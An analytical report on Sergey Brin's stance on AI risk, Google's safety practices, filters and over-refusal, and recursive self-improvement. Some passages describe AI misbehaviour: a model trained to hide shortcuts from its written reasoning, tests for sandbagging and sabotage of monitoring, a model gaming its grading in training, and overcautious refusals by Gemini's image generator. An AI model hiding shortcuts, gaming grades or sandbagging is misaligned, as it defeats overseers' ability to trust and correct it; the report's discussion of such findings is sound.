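Brin's most direct discussion of AI risk predates his return. It appears in Alphabet's *2017 Founders' Letter*, which he wrote while he was still the company's president and which The Register covered in April 2018 in *Google founder Sergey Brin promises to protect humanity from AI*. He called the new spring in AI the most significant development in computing in his lifetime. He also asked how it would affect jobs, how people could understand what these systems were doing "under the hood", whether they were fair, how they might manipulate people, and whether they were safe.

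Brin used "safety" to cover everything from "fears of sci-fi style sentience" to checking that self-driving cars work. He wrote that technology companies had historically been "wide-eyed and idealistic", that people were raising legitimate concerns, and that Alphabet had to proceed with "deep responsibility, care, and humility". He was optimistic overall and expected Alphabet to lead in ethics as well as technology.

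Since 2023 Brin has mostly talked about what AI does for the people who use it. At Stanford, when the university's president asked whether we are ready for the speed of the technology, he acknowledged "doom and gloom forecasts here and there" but said people were getting great use out of AI. He said few people have experts on hand for every question about health, work or chip design, and an AI can give them a decent overview on a phone. As for mistakes, he said the systems are "periodically dumb enough that you're always like supervising them anyway".

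In January 2026, at a public discussion for the Aspen Center for Physics, Brin called AI "the great equalizer" because an Android phone costs under a hundred dollars and gives its owner access to the best information and now the best reasoning. The transcript, *Short Preview of Sabrina debating AGI with Google founder Sergey Brin* (2026), seems to mix up its speakers in places, but this passage is plainly Brin's. He had conceded at All-In that Google's best models use too much computing power to be free to everyone at once. But he said that each new free version is usually as good as the previous paid one. If that holds, poorer users get the same help some months later, which is still far more than most of them had before.

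This is a serious case because the benefits are large and already here, they spread at low cost, and people catch the errors. Google's own history also suggests that a company that holds back alone may only put a less cautious rival in charge, though Brin has not made the argument in these terms.

Supervision is the weakest part. People supervise AI closely because it makes mistakes, so they will probably do less of it as mistakes become rarer. Brin himself gave a reason to doubt reassurances based on AI's current flaws. *Sergey Brin on artificial intelligence* quotes him saying on a podcast in May 2026 that society would have to "adjust to adjusting". He explained that people plan around what the latest model can do, but that it is much harder to plan for a world in which AI keeps improving.

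Google already uses AI for some of this work. In *谢尔盖·布林现身"开放麦* (Yara, 2026), a Chinese version of the June session, Brin describes using AI to build AI, including to monitor training runs and generate training data. He said this took up most of his team's daily effort. He also said that even Google does not know exactly where the limits of Gemini's abilities are. This is a candid answer to his 2018 question about what happens inside these systems, but he did not discuss what it means for safety.

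Hassabis has been more explicit about controlling self-improving AI. At I/O, Kantrowitz asked him whether he was trying to cause an intelligence explosion with AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that designs better algorithms. "No, not an uncontrolled one," Hassabis replied. Brin works on self-improvement and defines AGI by it, but he has not publicly set out what checks a self-improving AI should have.

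Brin's references to the worst outcomes have been jokes or deflections. At Aspen, after a talk that included a graph of the future ending in either utopia or extinction, he observed, according to the transcript, that GDP per capita would rise in both cases. GDP per capita is output divided by population, so it can also rise when the population falls. When an All-In host brought up Larry Page's old comment that humans were a stepping stone in evolution, Brin neither endorsed nor rejected the idea. He answered that "us nerdy guys" sometimes have too much wine. He added that he was not bothered by AI being better than he was at mathematics and coding, because he used it as a tool, but that he might see it differently if it became more capable.

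### Do threats make models work better?

At the same event, Brin made his best-known remark about how models behave. A host said he got "sassy" with Gemini and that it seemed to help. Brin replied that all models, not just Google's, "tend to do better if you threaten them", even with physical violence, and gave the example of threatening to kidnap the model. He said people in AI don't talk about this much because it makes them feel weird.

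Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested this claim in *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025). They gave five models from Google and OpenAI difficult multiple-choice questions, including 198 in graduate-level science, and asked each question 25 times per prompt. Threatening the models or offering them tips generally made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On individual questions, though, changing the prompt could raise accuracy by up to 36 percentage points or lower it by up to 35, and the researchers could not tell in advance which would happen.

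Someone who threatens a model once and gets a better answer could easily form the same impression as Brin. The study covered only multiple-choice questions and a few models, so threats may still help with other tasks, or may have helped with earlier models. Brin did use the word "historically", but his claim was about all models, and the evidence does not support it.

In June 2026 Brin gave "think step by step" as an example of an odd prompt that works. He said that telling a model this sounded like "the dumbest thing ever" but led to a significant increase in AI capability.

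### Jobs

At the 2023 hackathon, when asked how people would get by if AI did all their work, Brin joked that he didn't need the income and wasn't paid anyway. At Stanford, he said AI would certainly change careers but that nobody could yet say how. He advised students not to give up computer science just because AI can code. He said AI is probably even better at comparative literature, since a wrong sentence in an essay does less damage than a serious bug in a program.

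He thinks managers' jobs are exposed to AI too. At All-In he called management "the easiest thing to do with AI" and described an internal tool that could read a whole work chat. He had it summarize the discussion and assign tasks, then pasted the result into the chat without at first telling his colleagues that AI had written it. He also asked it who deserved promotion. It picked a quiet engineer he hadn't noticed, and her manager agreed. This is a single success reported by Brin himself, so it doesn't show how often the tool would pick the wrong person.

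Brin drew his most hopeful argument, from June 2026, from games. People kept playing chess after a computer beat the champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, and Brin said human play improved after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading Go players. This is a good reason to expect people to go on enjoying skills that machines have mastered, but a much weaker one to expect them to go on earning a living from them. Chess fans pay to watch a human play, whereas a company buying software or accounts mostly wants the result.

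### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, staff at several AI companies asked for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. On 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Huamani (2026) describes leading executives' positions in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had the most detailed plan, which included giving outside evaluators employee-like access to the laboratories. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported slowing down, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia wanted each company to set its own pace. Hassabis said of Amodei's proposal that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct".

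There is no known public statement by Brin on these calls, or on AI regulation since his return, though news coverage may have missed one. His known appeals for speed, including the one at the April town hall, came before September and concerned Google's position against its rivals. He could still support a slowdown that would bind everyone, as Altman and Amodei do while running companies in the same race. Hassabis's agreement does not show that Brin agrees. Brin's regret over chatbots could lead him either way, because someone who believes that holding back alone only helps a rival might oppose a slowdown, or might support one only if rivals slowed down too.

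## What safety advocates object to and what the evidence shows

Safety advocates often criticise Google, but few seem to have criticised Brin by name. Most of the named reactions to his memos came from journalists and were about working hours, as Wilkins's was. The Verge came closest to a safety objection in February 2025, when it wrote that Brin was using his power to "seemingly push for removing Gemini's guardrails". The Briefing (2025), a nightly column from The Information, instead asked why Brin, as one of the two people who control Google, doesn't make the changes he thinks should happen there.

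Others have criticized Google's leaders for reasons that have little to do with Brin's memos. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) explains that he resigned as a research scientist after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that, by his account, had no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. His complaint is about military contracts and broken ethics promises, so it should not count as a reaction to Brin's push for AGI.

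Advocates mostly object to the things Brin asks for, whoever asks for them: fewer filters, more speed and AI that improves itself.

### What "nanny products" could mean

In his 2025 memo, Brin complained about filters without saying which ones. He may have meant filters that cause over-refusal, in which a model turns down a harmless request. He may also have meant dangerous-capability safeguards, the tests and limits that keep a model from helping someone cause severe harm, such as by building a biological weapon. Hardly anyone defends over-refusal, so the dispute is about whether he meant the safeguards too.

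His wording favours the narrower reading, since "nanny" suggests fussing over people and his remedy was to "trust our users". Trusting users makes sense when they ask about a medicine, but not when they ask how to grow a pathogen. However, Google uses the word "filters" for both kinds of protection. PC Gamer quotes a Google report from February 2026 on "blocking access to dangerous capabilities by using filters to prevent misuse". An engineer who read in the memo that Google's products were overrun with filters could not tell which ones to leave unchanged.

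A filter can also annoy many people while working as intended. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100,000 requests is dangerous, and that a filter catches 90 percent of those but wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it stops nine dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. That trade-off is unacceptable for a filter on rude jokes, because a joke that gets through does little damage, but it may be acceptable for a filter on biological weapons. Brin's complaint is therefore fair for some filters and dangerous for others, and he did not distinguish between them.

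Because of a badly made filter, Gemini's image generator produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis in February 2024 and would not draw accurate pictures of some other historical figures. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior Google executive, explained that month that the company had tuned the generator to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. The tuning gave users false history and did not protect anyone from severe harm. Google stopped the generator from making pictures of people, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*, reports that Alphabet lost $90 billion in market value.

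Brin's comments on the failure that March are a more useful guide to handling filters than his memo. He said Google had "definitely messed up", "mostly due to not thorough testing". He also said the company did not know why its model leaned left in many cases, but that this was not intentional. After some fixes, he expected the model to be at least 80 percent better on the cases Google had tested. These comments support testing filters more carefully, but not removing them in general. The memo a year later did not mention testing them.

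Loosening only the annoying filters may be difficult. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that a single set of model weights has to satisfy perhaps 100 constraints. A change meant to improve one, such as safety, has unexpected effects on the others. Relaxing safety probably has unexpected effects too, so training a model to refuse fewer harmless questions might also make it refuse fewer dangerous ones. The problem is smaller for filters that run separately from the model, since engineers can remove those one at a time.

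Whatever Brin meant, there is good evidence that Google kept its safeguards against severe harm after the memo. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which appeared about 20 months later, has sections on blocking misuse while people use the model, monitoring it after launch and acting against accounts. Google also assessed how well its safeguards cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological harm, and how they hold up against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's limits. Another section covers trusted access, which means giving vetted users abilities that a company withholds from everyone else. This is a safer way to trust users than removing a filter for all of them. The report cannot show whether Google's protections would have been stronger without the memo.

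### Does pressure for speed cut testing?

Safety advocates worry that a race rewards the company that tests least. Each company can reason that a rival will release a similar model anyway, so waiting another month would achieve nothing. Brin pressed staff to move faster in both memos and at the April 2026 town hall, so it is reasonable to ask whether testing suffered.

The main public dispute concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in late March 2025, a month after Brin's first memo. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that the model still had no model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety testing. Google had signed up to a G7 code that commits companies to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of advanced systems. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it made similar promises and added that it would be transparent about its risk assessments.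 In August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI released an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

In response, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the development team's evaluations and separate "assurance evaluations" were done before the release, and that a report was "forthcoming". Google had also labelled the March version experimental, but people outside the company could already use it, and they needed the information most in the first weeks after release. Google published a model card later in April.

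The dispute is strong evidence that Google was late in keeping a promise, but weak evidence that it cut tests, and even weaker evidence about Brin's influence. One month is a short time to change how a company trains, tests and documents a large model, so much of the work on Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably finished before he wrote his memo. He also gave no instructions in the memo about safety tests or model cards. The timing is only suggestive without a record of a decision that his pressure changed.

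Brin's comment on the image generator is better evidence for the advocates' general worry. Google launched the product while trying to catch up with OpenAI, and Brin blamed the failure on inadequate testing.

Google's documentation had improved a great deal by October 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's general release on 13 October, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) followed two hours later with a description of Google's safety work on it. The full safety report, which is more than 90 pages long, covers outside testing for weapons-related risks, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and considers whether the model can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it.

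Google produced all this in a year when Brin was pushing harder than before, so pressure for speed does not always lead to poor documentation. But a long report can describe rushed tests. To judge the effect of the race, a reader would need to know how long the testers had and whether they asked for more time. Google delayed its flagship model by two months that summer, which shows that it will hold back a model that isn't competitive, but not that it would hold one back for safety.

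### Why self-improving AI worries advocates

Wiblin writes that most people working on AI safety think AI systems will probably end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's unless developers make a massive effort to prevent it. Recursive self-improvement, which Brin wants Google to pursue, could leave less time for that effort.

Suppose a company takes 26 weeks to build each model and six weeks to test it for severe risks. If AI doubles the pace of development, a new model arrives every 13 weeks and testing takes up nearly half of that time. At four times the original pace, a new model arrives every six and a half weeks, so testers barely finish one before the next is ready. The company then has to test faster or delay finished models, and a company in a race will not want to delay them. AI could speed up the testing too, but then people would be relying on it to check the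 models it helped build.

Advocates also fear that a model with a hidden flaw could pass the flaw to its successor through training data it writes, or overlook a problem in a training run it is supposed to monitor. Google already uses AI for both tasks. As AI does more of this work, people see less of it and have fewer chances to notice faults.

Dragan and Popa describe an accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a task. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, so anyone who checked only the notes would have concluded that it was behaving better. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. People noticed in this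 case, but the example suggests that an AI system training its own successor could teach it to hide a fault without anyone intending it.

Argon's own results were more reassuring. It did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

In his newsletter Import AI in 2025, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark commended Google DeepMind for "being honest about the challenge of misalignment" in a paper on AGI safety. Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. Clark was perplexed that such worrying statements from AI companies did not get more attention.

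The best reply to the advocates comes from Shah, who argues that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems end up with catastrophic goals by default. He works for Google, which has an interest in this view, but he has worked on AI safety since 2017. If he is right, faster progress is less likely to end in disaster than most of his colleagues believe. But his argument concerns what happens by default, and a serious risk can justify careful testing even if it is not the most likely outcome.

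### Has AI sped up Google's own progress?

These fears are more urgent if AI is already making AI development much faster. In October 2026, Google reported that it had found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development, and that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's internal index of model capability had been rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

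In late November, Kavukcuoglu said that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the division's gains. This seems to contradict the report, which was only about six weeks old.

Both statements could be true, because the safety report measured whether the whole process had become faster, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about one cause of the gains. AI might save researchers a lot of time on code and debugging while training runs take as long as ever. AI could also be a major and growing factor even though the index showed no acceleration. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress should slow down, and AI's help may be keeping it steady.

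The situation may also have changed. Google released more capable versions of Gemini 4 after Argon, and its researchers had several more weeks to use the new models. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figures, and an executive has reasons to make his division's methods sound impressive. Google also has reasons to report a small speed-up in a safety document, since a large one would raise questions about whether it should slow down.

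The October finding is the better evidence because it is based on measurements. For now, it counts against the claim that Brin's push has already set off a runaway process at Google. It is less reassuring about the future because Brin and Kavukcuoglu both want the speed-up that Google did not find.

### Who answers for the decisions

As head of Google DeepMind, Kavukcuoglu is formally responsible for its work, and any manager who grants one of Brin's requests is responsible for the result. Brin also has the legal duties of a director. On this view, his lack of an executive post matters little, because an executive has to approve everything he wants.

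Few managers can comfortably refuse a founder with so many votes, which weakens this defence. His requests also leave no public record. If Cai's single source is right that Brin has steered resources toward recursive self-improvement, outsiders cannot tell whether any came from safety research. There is no evidence that any did. Google could settle the question by describing how it divides its computing power.

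A formal post does not guarantee an answer either. Before the Pentagon deal, Turner wrote to Pichai, Hassabis and Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian, asking them to stop working with US immigration enforcement. He says they never replied.

The August 2026 reshuffle also changed who has a say over safety. Hassabis has spoken more explicitly than Brin about controlling AI self-improvement. He and Pichai wrote that he would work on "strategic and global AGI matters" and advise Kavukcuoglu. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind was losing some of its independence as Google absorbed it. One called the change a "small step" in a continuing trend.

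Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that in early September Google was moving its AI responsibility team, of about 90 people, from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team assesses whether Google's models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect people psychologically. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, the move raised fears that the team would lose independence, access and some of its ability to detect threats.

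Helen King, who leads the team, disagreed. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian account of the dispute, reports her assurance that the team would keep its remit, access to DeepMind, computing resources and headcount. She also said publishing research would remain important. Google said it was bringing safety and responsibility teams together to give them more influence over its models and products.

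Google had given nearly the opposite reason when it moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind in April 2024, two months after the image failure. It wrote in *Building for our AI future* that it wanted them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Both reasons are plausible. People who test models need to work closely with those who build them, but they also need enough distance to deliver bad news. Leaving DeepMind could free King's team from the deadlines of the people whose work it checks. But global affairs is an odd place for a team that needs independence, because part of its job is to defend Google's position to governments.

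No known evidence shows that Brin asked for the move, and it concerns King's team, not Shah's technical safety group. The move's effect will depend mostly on what happens when King's team finds a serious problem shortly before a release. King's reported assurances cover access and resources, but not whether her team can delay a model that Kavukcuoglu or Brin wants to release.
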